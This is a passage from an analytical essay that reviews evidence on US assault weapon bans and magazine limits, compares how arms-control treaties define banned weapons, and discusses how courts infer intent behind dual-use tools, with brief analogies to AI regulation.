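After the ban, assault weapons fell as a share of crime guns in all six cities researchers examined: Baltimore, Miami, Milwaukee, Boston, St. Louis and Anchorage. The declines ranged from 17% in Milwaukee to 72% in Boston, and most were between 32% and 40%. The cities were not a random sample, but they are far apart and the share fell in every one.

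National figures suggest the same thing but are less reliable. Police can ask the federal firearms bureau to trace a gun's history, and assault weapons fell from 5.4% of these traces in 1992–93 to 1.6% in 2001–02. Part of that drop occurred because many police forces began tracing more of the guns they recovered. A force that recovers 100 guns a year, two of them assault weapons, might request traces on 20 guns, including one of the two. Assault weapons would then make up 5% of its traces. If the force began tracing every gun, that share would fall to 2% even if crime stayed the same.

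Koper and colleagues therefore looked at years in which total traces fell slightly, because such changes probably mattered less then. In 1999 and 2000, traces of assault weapons fell by 11% a year, compared with 2–3% for all guns. When they included the redesigned legal versions, the decline was still 6% a year. Criminals had replaced some, but not all, of the banned guns with near copies.

Pistols accounted for most of the fall. The researchers found no clear decline for assault rifles, partly because criminals seldom used them and partly because the records did not always distinguish a banned rifle from its legal successor.

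Large magazines were a different matter. Before the ban, guns equipped with them made up between 14% and 26% of crime guns, far more than assault weapons did. In the three cities with figures from both periods, their share changed as follows:

| City and guns counted | Share with large magazines before the ban | Share after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, guns from violent crimes | 14.0% (1993) | 14.4% (1995–2003) |
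| Milwaukee, guns from murder investigations | 20.9% (1991–93) | 32.4% (1995–98) |
| Anchorage and other parts of Alaska, handguns from serious crimes | 26.2% (1992–93) | 22.4% (1995–2002) |

Only the rise in Milwaukee was statistically significant. Among all the guns that Baltimore police recovered, the share with large magazines did fall, to 10.3% by 2002–03. But police had begun to focus on people carrying guns illegally, who probably prefer small pistols, and the share did not fall similarly among guns from violent crimes.

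Since criminals were still using large magazines, Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the drop in gun violence. Shootings had not become less deadly either. About 2.9% of violent gun crimes ended in a death in 1992–93, and almost the same share did in 2001–02. In an earlier study, the team had estimated that gun murders in 1995 were about 7% below the expected number. That estimate assumed that criminals were using fewer large magazines, and the later figures undermined that assumption.

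These findings are strong evidence that the ban achieved little in its first several years, but weaker evidence about what a magazine limit could do if large magazines became scarce. Koper and colleagues expected the benefits to come later and probably be small, "perhaps too small for reliable measurement."

### How many people a magazine limit could save

The best figures for estimating the possible gain come from a study of police reports on handgun attacks in Jersey City from 1992 to 1996. Attackers fired more than 10 shots in 2.5–3% of the incidents in which anyone fired. By the lower count, there were six such attacks, in which the attackers fired 83 shots in total and wounded seven people, or 4.7% of everyone shot in the sample.

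Koper and colleagues take 5% as a reasonable upper limit on what the ban could achieve. The ban would reach that limit only if 10-round magazines prevented every injury in those attacks, including injuries from the first 10 shots. It is more realistic to assume that each of the six attackers would have stopped at 10 shots, for a total of 60 instead of 83. At the same hit rate, they would have wounded about five people instead of seven. That is two fewer of the sample's roughly 149 gunshot victims, a reduction of 1.3%.

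Attackers shot and killed or wounded about 58,800 people in the United States in 2000. A 5% reduction would have spared about 2,900 of them, and a 1.3% reduction about 760. Either reduction would be worthwhile but hard to detect, because the number of gun murders changed by as much as 11% from one year to the next between 1991 and 2002, for reasons unrelated to magazines.

Six attacks in one city are a very weak basis for a national estimate. Nobody recorded whether the attackers had large magazines or reloaded small ones, and someone who reloads can keep firing under any limit. New Jersey already banned magazines of more than 15 rounds, so long bursts of fire may have been more common elsewhere.

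The calculation also leaves out people who are hit more than once. In Milwaukee, murder victims shot with large-magazine guns had 3.2 wounds on average, compared with 2.1 for those shot with smaller-magazine guns. In Jersey City, 26% of people shot twice died, compared with 16% of those shot once. However, attackers determined to kill may both choose large magazines and fire more often, in which case smaller magazines would prevent fewer deaths than these figures suggest. A national survey of prisoners found no sign that those who had fired assault weapons were more likely to hit someone.

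### Studies of mass shootings

A magazine limit should matter more when an attacker means to shoot as many people as possible. *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines*, a 2026 report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, finds that mass shootings from 2016 to 2025 had four times as many victims when the attacker used an assault weapon or a large magazine. This comparison has the same weakness as the Milwaukee one, because attackers who want to shoot the most people may choose these weapons.

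Studies of the laws avoid this problem by comparing places or periods instead of attackers. *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019) compared states, as did Rocque and colleagues. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* (Post, Mason and colleagues, 2021) followed the whole country over time, and *Public Mass Shootings* (Lundberg, 2024) updated that work.

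| Study | Shootings counted | Comparison | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarevas and colleagues | 69 that killed at least six people, 1990–2017 | States and years with and without a magazine limit | Without a limit, more than twice the rate of shootings and three times the deaths |
| Post and colleagues | 170 in public that killed at least four, 1966–2019 | National trend before, during and after the federal ban | The ban prevented 11 shootings |
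| Lundberg | 184 in public that killed at least four, 1966–2022 | The same | The ban prevented up to five shootings |
| Rocque and colleagues | 155 in public that killed at least four and had no link to other crime, 1976–2018 | States and years with and without each of eight gun laws | Magazine limits cut deaths by 38% and non-fatal injuries by 77%; no effect found for assault weapon bans |

Klarevas and colleagues used one statistical model for whether a state had a high-fatality shooting in a given year and another for the number of deaths. They controlled for ten other factors and gave each state its own baseline. States without a magazine limit still did significantly worse. But there were only 69 shootings across 50 states and 28 years. Counting each state in each year separately, about 95% of the observations were zero, so the result could change if a few attacks had happened in different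 places. The researchers also assumed a steady trend over time. If something else had temporarily reduced mass shootings across the country between 1994 and 2004, they might have attributed the drop to the federal ban.

Klarevas gave expert evidence for California in litigation over its gun laws (*Supp Expert Report of Louis Klarevas ISO Defendant*, 2023). That is a reason to check his methods, which other researchers can do because the data are public, but it does not make his findings wrong.

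Post and colleagues took the average number of shootings over each five-year period and asked whether its trend changed when the ban began and ended. They controlled for population and the homicide rate. They extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the ban, and concluded that keeping the ban until 2019 would have prevented 30 more shootings, in which 339 people died.

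This method has no comparison group, because the ban applied everywhere at once. Anything else that changed at about the same time could explain the result, and Lundberg mentions the growth of the internet, changes in news coverage and rising gun sales. The five-year average also makes it harder to tell when changes happened. The figure for 1995, the first full year of the ban, includes four years that were mostly or wholly before it. Neighbouring figures share four of their five years, so the series contains much less independent information than the same number of separate yearly figures would.

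The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. By Lundberg's count, there were 55 mass shootings in the 29 years before the ban (1.9 a year), 34 in the ten years of the ban (3.4 a year) and 95 in the 18 years after it (5.3 a year). Mass shootings were more frequent during the ban than before it, so the ban looks successful only if they would otherwise have become even more frequent. They may well have, since the number had been rising for decades, but no one can observe what would have happened without the ban.

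With three more years of data and a slightly different model, the estimate of shootings prevented fell from 11 to five, while the estimate for a continued ban rose from 30 to 38. An effect of five shootings in a decade is within the range of chance variation. Lundberg acknowledges that the projections become less certain the further they extend beyond 2004. The paper also gives the total number of shootings as 184 in one place and 192 in another, which makes such a small effect harder to trust.

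Post and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that mass shooters "require assault weapons and LCMs" (large-capacity magazines). In Lundberg's data, 76 of 192 attackers used neither.

Rocque and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of assault weapon bans from those of magazine limits, but they had few cases to compare. By their definitions, six states banned assault weapons in 2018, and all six also limited magazines. Only Colorado and Vermont had a magazine limit alone. The comparison therefore depends on those two states and on earlier years when a state had one law without the other. The study found no effect for assault weapon bans, which may mean that the bans do nothing or that there were too few cases to detect an effect. Testing eight laws also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of the laws had any effect and the tests were independent, there would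 still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one appeared significant at the usual 5% level.

In 2020, Koper used the casualties in past mass shootings to estimate that magazine limits could reduce deaths in such attacks by 11–15% and the total number of people shot by a quarter. He regarded these figures as probable upper bounds. They are projected from attacks with different weapons rather than measured after a law changed, so they assume that the magazine itself caused much of the difference in casualties. They are also far below the 38% and 77% reported by Rocque and colleagues, which suggests that those larger figures are partly due to chance.

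### Why the results differ

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. Rocque and colleagues find that magazine limits reduce the number of victims but not the number of shootings, whereas Klarevas and colleagues find that limits reduce both. Klarevas and colleagues count only shootings with at least six deaths. If having to reload reduces an attack's death toll from seven to five, the attack drops out of their count, while Rocque and colleagues still count it, with two fewer deaths. Both results could therefore be correct even if magazine limits never deterred anyone from attacking.

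The same reasoning applies to the 11 shootings that Post and colleagues say the ban prevented. The researchers suggest that some people will not attack without military-style weapons. But the attacks may still have happened and killed three people instead of four.

Definitions also explain why published counts of mass shootings vary so widely. The Gun Violence Archive includes any incident in which four people are shot, even if nobody dies, and recorded 2,957 from 2013 to 2020, or about 370 a year. That is a hundred times the rate that Rocque and colleagues report. Most such incidents involve fewer shots than a massacre, so a magazine limit is less likely to affect them.

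Post and colleagues argue that earlier research missed the ban's effect by including all gun homicides, of which mass shootings are a very small share. They are right that this could hide an effect on mass shootings. But the earlier research is more useful to a legislator who wants to reduce murder in general, because it covers all gun homicides.

Studies of state laws can compare states in the same year, which controls for national changes such as the spread of the internet. But people can carry guns and magazines across state lines, which weakens state laws and makes them look less effective than a national law might be. From 1994 to 2004 the federal ban limited new magazines in every state, so there was no state without a limit to compare against.

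### Recent research and other countries

*The only friend I had was my gun*, a 2025 study of American school shootings, found no decline in shootings during the federal ban, apart from a dip in the early 2000s. It concludes that attackers' access to guns shifted to the home, where guns were plentiful. Of 24 school shooters between 1993 and 2005, only two had obtained their weapons legally. The shift probably owes more to other laws of that period, such as background checks and the federal ban on handgun possession by juveniles, than to the ban on assault weapons, but it still illustrates that restricting sales does little about guns already in the home.

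Other countries have gone further than the United States, and the results are equally disputed. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* found no distinguishable change in mass homicide deaths after laws that included bans on paramilitary-style guns and magazine limits. Deaths had been declining gradually since 1974, which makes any additional effect of the laws hard to detect.

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles in 1996 and bought back those people already owned. Studies counted 13 shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before the law and none in the years they examined afterwards. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* (2025) objects that six of the 13 were spree shootings with only two or three victims at a time, which any gun would have allowed, and that the attackers in five of the other seven used types of gun that the law did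 not ban. It also cites four later mass shootings. If this is correct, the law would have removed the attacker's weapon in only a few of the 13 cases, though such a large buyback may have had wider effects on who owned guns.

### RAND's grades

RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, in January. It draws on 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun law. RAND grades the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, with supportive the highest. "Limited" means roughly that at least one sound study found a significant effect and no equally good study contradicted it. RAND's published grades for these bans, with the year in which each appeared or was quoted, include the following:

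| Effect | Assault weapon bans | Magazine limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total homicides and gun homicides (2026) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Mass shootings (2023) | Inconclusive | Limited evidence of a reduction |
| Sales and prices before a ban begins (2020) | Limited evidence of a rise | Limited evidence of a rise |

The homicide grades come from a passage quoted by NRA-ILA (2026), which argues that RAND could find no evidence that either ban controls crime. This fairly describes the research on homicide but leaves out mass shootings. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) raised the grade for magazine limits to "limited" for both the number of mass shootings and the deaths in them. Rosanna Smart, who helps lead the project, told Governing at the time that no other policy had even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. The grade for sales and prices comes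 from RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) and concerns the rush to buy before a ban.

"Inconclusive" means that good studies conflict or that their results are too uncertain to support a conclusion. It does not mean that a law failed. "Limited" is not a strong endorsement, since a single new study could change that rating.

### Function, appearance and how common a feature is

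The evidence favours limits on magazine size over bans on outward features. The better studies of states find fewer victims where the law limits magazine size, but there is no comparable evidence for banning bayonet mounts or folding stocks. Reason's *Mass Shootings* cites research estimating that assault weapons are used in 10–36% of mass shootings, and argues that banning them would still leave attackers with "plenty of equally lethal alternatives". That argument is hard to rebut when the banned and legal rifles differ only in outward features.

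This argument is weaker against a magazine limit, because a smaller magazine does change what the gun can do. Critics reply that mass shooters usually bring several magazines or several guns. Rocque and colleagues cite the criminologist Gary Kleck, who thinks such attackers could shoot as many people with small magazines as with large ones. How much a pause to reload matters depends on whether people can use it to escape or tackle the attacker, and nobody has measured how often they do.

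However, comparing the two bans does not isolate the effect of regulating function rather than appearance, because before 1994 criminals used large magazines several times as often as assault weapons. A law that covers a quarter of crime guns can do more good than one that covers 2%, even if both define the danger equally well.

The 1998 ban on importing rifles that could take large military magazines is a better comparison because it applied a functional test to a fairly small group of guns. Koper and colleagues found that police traces of these rifles fell 30% between 1998 and 2002, from 1,227 to 865, while traces of all guns rose 19%. They call the evidence tentative, and it covers the rifles' use in crime, not the number of people shot. Still, the traces suggest that criminals used these rifles less after the ban, whereas they kept using large magazines at the old rate.

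An effective limit on magazine size more likely than not reduces casualties in mass shootings, though by how much is very uncertain. It probably reduces total gun homicides by no more than a few per cent, if at all. The case that banning outward features saves lives is weaker still. Existing studies cannot rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect one.

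## Weapons treaties that ban by purpose, by design or by effect

American gun laws ban weapons based on their parts or the way they fire, but treaties have also used other tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans poisonous chemicals based on the holder's purpose, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers based on what they were designed to do. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions consider both a weapon's design and the harm it is likely to cause. Several of these treaties base their bans on both the object and the intent behind it, so a legislature can use both too.

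### Chemicals and their purposes

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Chlorine killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915 and also disinfects drinking water, and factories use phosgene, another First World War weapon, to make plastics. A ban on every toxic chemical would have shut down much of the chemical industry, and a ban on named chemicals would not have covered poisons invented later.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, solved this with the general purpose criterion. Under the definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control. The Trench's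 *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the treaty bans purposes rather than chemicals, so it applies to chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose a waterworks supplies 100,000 people with 200 litres a day each and adds two milligrams of chlorine to every litre. It needs 40 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 15 tonnes a year. An inspector who found ten tonnes in its store could apply the definition in four steps:

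1. Chlorine can kill people, so it is a toxic chemical and counts as a weapon unless the exception applies.
2. The waterworks wants it for disinfecting water, which is a permitted purpose.
3. Chlorine is a normal type of chemical for that purpose. Sarin, a nerve agent, would fail this step whatever the manager said it was for.
4. Ten tonnes is about eight months' supply, which is reasonable. A store of 500 tonnes would last 34 years, and the manager would have to explain it.

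If soldiers took two of the cylinders to drop on a town, those cylinders would become chemical weapons, even though the chlorine inside had not changed. The conditions on type and quantity make this intent rule easier to apply, because an inspector can identify and weigh a chemical but cannot observe its owner's intent.

The definition also covers munitions and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical attack. According to a course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, each component counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so an empty shell built to hold sarin is one too.

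### What the lists add

Because inspectors can't visit every place that keeps something poisonous, the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where the OPCW's inspectors go. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and includes sarin and mustard gas. Its criteria, given in the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018), include past use as a weapon and a chemical structure close to that of a listed poison. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which has much lighter rules because industry uses its chemicals in large amounts.

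WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) points out that a chemical can count as a weapon without being on a schedule. Chlorine, for example, is not on any schedule. A waterworks doesn't have to declare its chlorine supply, and the OPCW has no routine way to notice if some of it disappears.

Syria illustrates the risk of this gap. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Reports of chlorine attacks began the following spring. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW later blamed government forces for several of them. In January 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria and its ally Russia rejected the accusations.

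The general purpose criterion allows chlorine for purifying water but bans it as a weapon. Dropping it from a helicopter in Syria clearly broke that rule, so the investigators concentrated on who dropped it and from where. But the purpose was obvious only because the attack had already happened, and the penalties were light. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council.

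In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty's schedules did not list Novichoks at the time, so governments did not have to declare them, although the general purpose criterion already banned them as weapons. In November 2019, the treaty's members agreed to add several families of Novichoks and related nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty took effect. The change came into force on 7 June 2020. On 20 August that year, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and the OPCW found that the poison resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list.

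Within eleven weeks, the new list had therefore failed to cover a close relative of the chemicals on it. A law that banned only listed chemicals would have left that poison legal, just as the 1994 ban could leave a rifle slightly different from an AR-15 legal. The general purpose criterion covered the poison without an amendment.

### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test. According to the US government's analysis of the chemical treaty, the biological convention bans germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies their type and quantity. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

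The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia acknowledged the truth only in 1992. Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators.

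The American objection had some merit, because the condition on quantity is much weaker for living things. A laboratory can keep one small tube of bacteria for vaccine research and grow a dangerous amount in days, using equipment that also makes vaccines. An open-weight AI model is similar. Anyone who has one copy can make a thousand, so the number of copies someone holds is weak evidence of their purpose.

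Chemical inspections have limits too, and Syria never fully accounted for its stocks. Still, by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Nobody can give a comparable figure for biological weapons. The two treaties have nearly the same purpose test, so their different results must come mostly from something else, and inspection is the most obvious candidate.

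### Lasers designed to blind

A treaty that banned lasers able to blind people would have banned most military lasers. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and any of these lasers can hurt someone's eyes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina responsible for fine detail.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they also have other functions. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, so it doesn't cover a laser meant to damage a gunsight, even if that laser blinds the soldier looking through it. Armies must train their troops and take other feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers, but accidental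 blinding during lawful use doesn't breach the ban.

The design test was a compromise. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that in January 1995 an American delegate opposed any protocol, arguing that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". Nine months later the United States accepted a text that did not restrict those lasers. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. China had been offering the ZM-87, a laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and reportedly stopped making it around 2000.

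There is no well-documented case of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser since then. But the protocol doesn't forbid countries to develop or store such weapons, and it has no inspectors, so a secret stockpile could exist. It also doesn't cover most smaller incidents. In 2018 the Pentagon accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of injuring the eyes of two American airmen with a laser, which China denied. Even if the accusation was true, the injuries were minor, and the laser might have been made for some other purpose.

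### Mines that the victim sets off

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed" to explode when a person touches or comes near it, and to injure or kill. An earlier protocol applied only to mines "primarily designed" for this. The 1997 negotiators dropped "primarily" because a maker could have claimed that a mine's main function was something else.

The Claymore, a small American mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, shows how the definition works. The treaty allows it if a soldier watches the area and fires it by hand, but bans it if it has a tripwire. Removing the tripwire to comply also removes most of the danger to a farmer who walks past ten years later, so in that respect the trigger is a much better feature to regulate than a bayonet mount.

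The definition is less clear for anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban. Some have fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. The Red Cross regards these as anti-personnel mines, but some governments think the classification depends on the target the designer intended.

### Five conditions for escaping the cluster munition ban

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode, and they can kill people decades later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons but exempts some that carry several submunitions. The text held by the United Nations gives the reason for the exemption, which is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Rheinmetall's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper by the German arms maker, lists the conditions:

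| Condition for exemption | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Wide scattering |
| Each one heavier than four kilograms | Large numbers of small bombs |
| Each one finds and attacks a single target | Hitting whatever happens to be below |
| Each one has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Unexploded bombs |
| Each one also has an electronic means of switching itself off | Unexploded bombs whose self-destruct mechanism failed |

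A munition has to meet all five conditions, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* stresses. A shell with two heavy, target-seeking submunitions would be illegal if they could destroy themselves but not switch themselves off. Under the 1994 assault weapons ban, by contrast, a rifle became legal as soon as it had only one listed feature. Meeting every safety condition is much harder for a manufacturer than removing one part.

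Negotiators could have banned any submunition that failed more than, say, 1% of the time, but test results can understate failures in real use. The Israeli M85 had a self-destruct mechanism, and its supporters claimed a failure rate of around 1%, but researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10% had failed in Lebanon in 2006. A law that depends on an AI model's test scores could have the same problem. The five conditions avoid this problem because an inspector can check them on the weapon itself, but they are only a proxy, and a munition could meet all of them and still leave some unexploded bombs behind.

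The German companies Rheinmetall and Diehl already made an artillery shell with two target-seeking submunitions, the SMArt 155, which Germany considers exempt. The American company Textron made a bomb with 40 small warheads, far too many for the exemption, and advertised a very low failure rate. It announced in 2016 that it would end production, saying the political climate made export approvals hard to get, although the United States had never joined the treaty. The US Army replaced the bomblets in one of its rockets with about 180,000 tungsten fragments. The rocket still kills people over a wide area, but the fragments can't explode later. The army made the change because of an American policy on unexploded bombs. The treaty would not have required it to make the rocket less deadly on impact.

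### Casualties and compliance

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual Landmine Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999, the year the Mine Ban Treaty took effect, and about nine a day in 2013. The number then rose steeply with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Common Dreams reported at least 6,270 deaths and injuries in 2024. The Monitor counted 6,929 in 2025, or 19 a day, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar had the most, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602.

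These totals are a poor measure of whether the treaty works. They include explosives other than mines, and people can still step on mines laid before the treaty existed. Syria's total rose by more than half partly because refugees were returning home. Much of the new mine-laying is by armed groups or by governments outside the treaty, such as Russia and Myanmar.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026) reported that this was the third-highest total since counting began in 2010, with the peak of 1,172 in 2022. About nine-tenths of the casualties came from new attacks rather than old bombs, and none of the five countries known to have used the weapons belongs to the convention.

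The behaviour of members is better evidence. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any country after it joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) records that members have destroyed all their reported stockpiles, a total of nearly 1.5 million munitions and 179 million submunitions, though ten members keep some for purposes such as training. The draft also lists 18 countries outside the convention that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to.

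Countries that could easily do without these weapons were more likely to join, so some of this good record would have happened anyway. But that can't explain all of it, because Britain fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and still joined the convention and then destroyed its stocks.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to the draft review, this was the first withdrawal from any humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons. Other members reasonably worried that it would set a precedent.

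Five countries near Russia gave notice in summer 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is then at war. The last, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The five departures and Lebanon's joining have taken the treaty from 166 members to 162.

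Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). They have no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and many of them sympathise with a country under invasion.

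Abramson also reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines. In December 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a directive letting American commanders use self-deactivating mines anywhere in the world. The Mine Ban Treaty bans self-deactivating mines too, since it has no exemption like the one for cluster munitions.

### How the treaties compare

| Weapon | Clarity | New technology | Verification | Record |
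|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Depends on purpose, with type and quantity as evidence | Covers any new poison, though the lists lag behind | Declarations and inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, but attacks in Syria and several poisonings |
| Biological | Also depends on purpose, but quantity is poor evidence | Covers any new germ or toxin | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
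| Blinding lasers | Clear for a weapon made to blind, less so for one with other functions | Covers new lasers only if makers design them to blind | No inspections | No well-documented use |
| Anti-personnel mines | Clear, except for some anti-vehicle mines | Covers any mine designed for a person to set off, including homemade ones | Members' own reports, checked by campaigners | Over 50 million destroyed, then five withdrawals and use by Ukraine |
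| Cluster munitions | Very clear, because two conditions are numerical limits and the other three are specific technical features | Fixed limits that makers can design to | Members' own reports, checked by campaigners | No confirmed use by members, one withdrawal |

The purpose tests adapt best to new technology, while the technical limits are clearest to makers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of both advantages because it uses a broad test to define what is illegal and lists to decide what inspectors look at. An outdated list therefore weakens inspection but doesn't make a new poison legal.

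### Why some bans hold

Wording explains only part of these results. The blinding laser protocol has vaguer wording than the cluster munition treaty and no way to detect cheating, yet its record looks cleaner. The most likely reason is that armies never much wanted blinding lasers. Bullets stop enemy soldiers more easily, and the United States gave up little by accepting the ban. Chemical weapons have also been of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, though they remained effective against civilians in Syria.

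The mine withdrawals are an opposite case that suggests the same thing. The definition of a mine was the same in 2025 as in 1997, but after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's neighbours decided that mines were worth having again. Many other members still argue that mines harm civilians more than they help armies.

Stigma matters too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) predicted that the cluster munition treaty would in time influence countries outside it, and there is some evidence for this. Abramson notes that the United States, which never joined the mine treaty, used such mines only once in the decades that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine. Textron's decision to stop making its bomb is further evidence. But stigma can fade. The annual UN resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty won 144 to 148 votes a year in 2021–2023,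 but only 121 in 2024 and 138 in 2025, according to the draft review.

Governments and companies value the most capable AI models far more than any army valued blinding lasers. Even with a well-drafted definition, a treaty against building such models would therefore put its members under the kind of pressure that drove Russia's neighbours out of the mine treaty. A ban limited to models that help people make biological weapons would probably last longer, because few governments would openly claim to need them.

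## Can intent be proved, and in time?

The purpose test in the chemical weapons treaty works partly because inspectors can check whether the amount of a chemical fits its stated use. Software has no comparable quantity, so a court has to infer why a developer built an AI tool from what the developer did and how the tool was designed and sold. This works well when the seller wants the crime to happen. Courts have much less evidence to use when a developer was careless, and there may be no guilty intent to find when an AI agent acts on its own.

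### Sales, design and advertising as evidence

Sometimes the size of a buyer's orders is enough to prove the seller's intent. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed a few hundred a year. Selling morphine to doctors was legal, but the company had encouraged huge orders for so long that the Court inferred it had joined in this doctor's illegal trade.

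Design and advertising mattered more in the case of StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly recorded calls and messages. US law forbids selling a device if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. Prosecutors also had a business plan describing most expected buyers as people who suspected their partners of cheating. The seller, Hammad Akbar, pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid a $500,000 fine.

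Intent is harder to prove when a product has many lawful uses. *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films illegally. The Supreme Court held that a distributor is liable if its object is to promote such copying. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier copying service, and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court said the failure to filter would not have been enough on its own to make them liable.

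That limit protects careless developers as well as honest ones. Suppose three companies each sell a photo editor that can undress the person in a picture. The first discovers this in testing and builds a filter. The second never tests. The third finds out but releases the editor without a filter because it decides that one would put off customers. None of them has the purpose of producing such pictures, so a purpose rule treats all three alike. A recklessness rule could reach the third company, and a negligence rule could also reach the second.

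### Hacking tools and the word "likely"

Security testers and criminals use many of the same programs, so laws on hacking tools had to deal with this problem long before laws on AI did. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention requires its members to ban tools "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, but only if the supplier intends them to be used for such a crime. It exempts authorised testing. The design condition protects the seller of an ordinary program if a customer misuses it. Researchers who write attack code to demonstrate a flaw are protected because they don't intend it to be used for crime.

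In 2007, Germany banned programs whose purpose is computer crime, which alarmed its security industry. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the industry's complaints in 2009 but gave it most of the reassurance it wanted. The judges explained that a program isn't illegal just because it is useful to criminals. Its developer must have meant it for crime, and there must be outward signs of that purpose.

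Since 2008, Britain's Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to supply a tool intending that somebody will hack with it, or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The second offence requires no bad purpose, but it is unclear whether misuse has to be likely for a particular sale or across all sales. If one customer in 100,000 will misuse a program, a company with a million customers can expect about ten to do so. Misuse by someone is then almost certain, even though each sale is 99.999% likely to be innocent.

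Under their guidance, British prosecutors deal with this by considering whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether it is on general sale, and whether many people use it lawfully. A frontier coding model would pass this test easily, but a program for breaking into hospital networks, sold anonymously on a criminal forum, would not. The guidance is sensible, but in practice it makes the offence much more like a purpose rule.

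### Texas and "sole intent"

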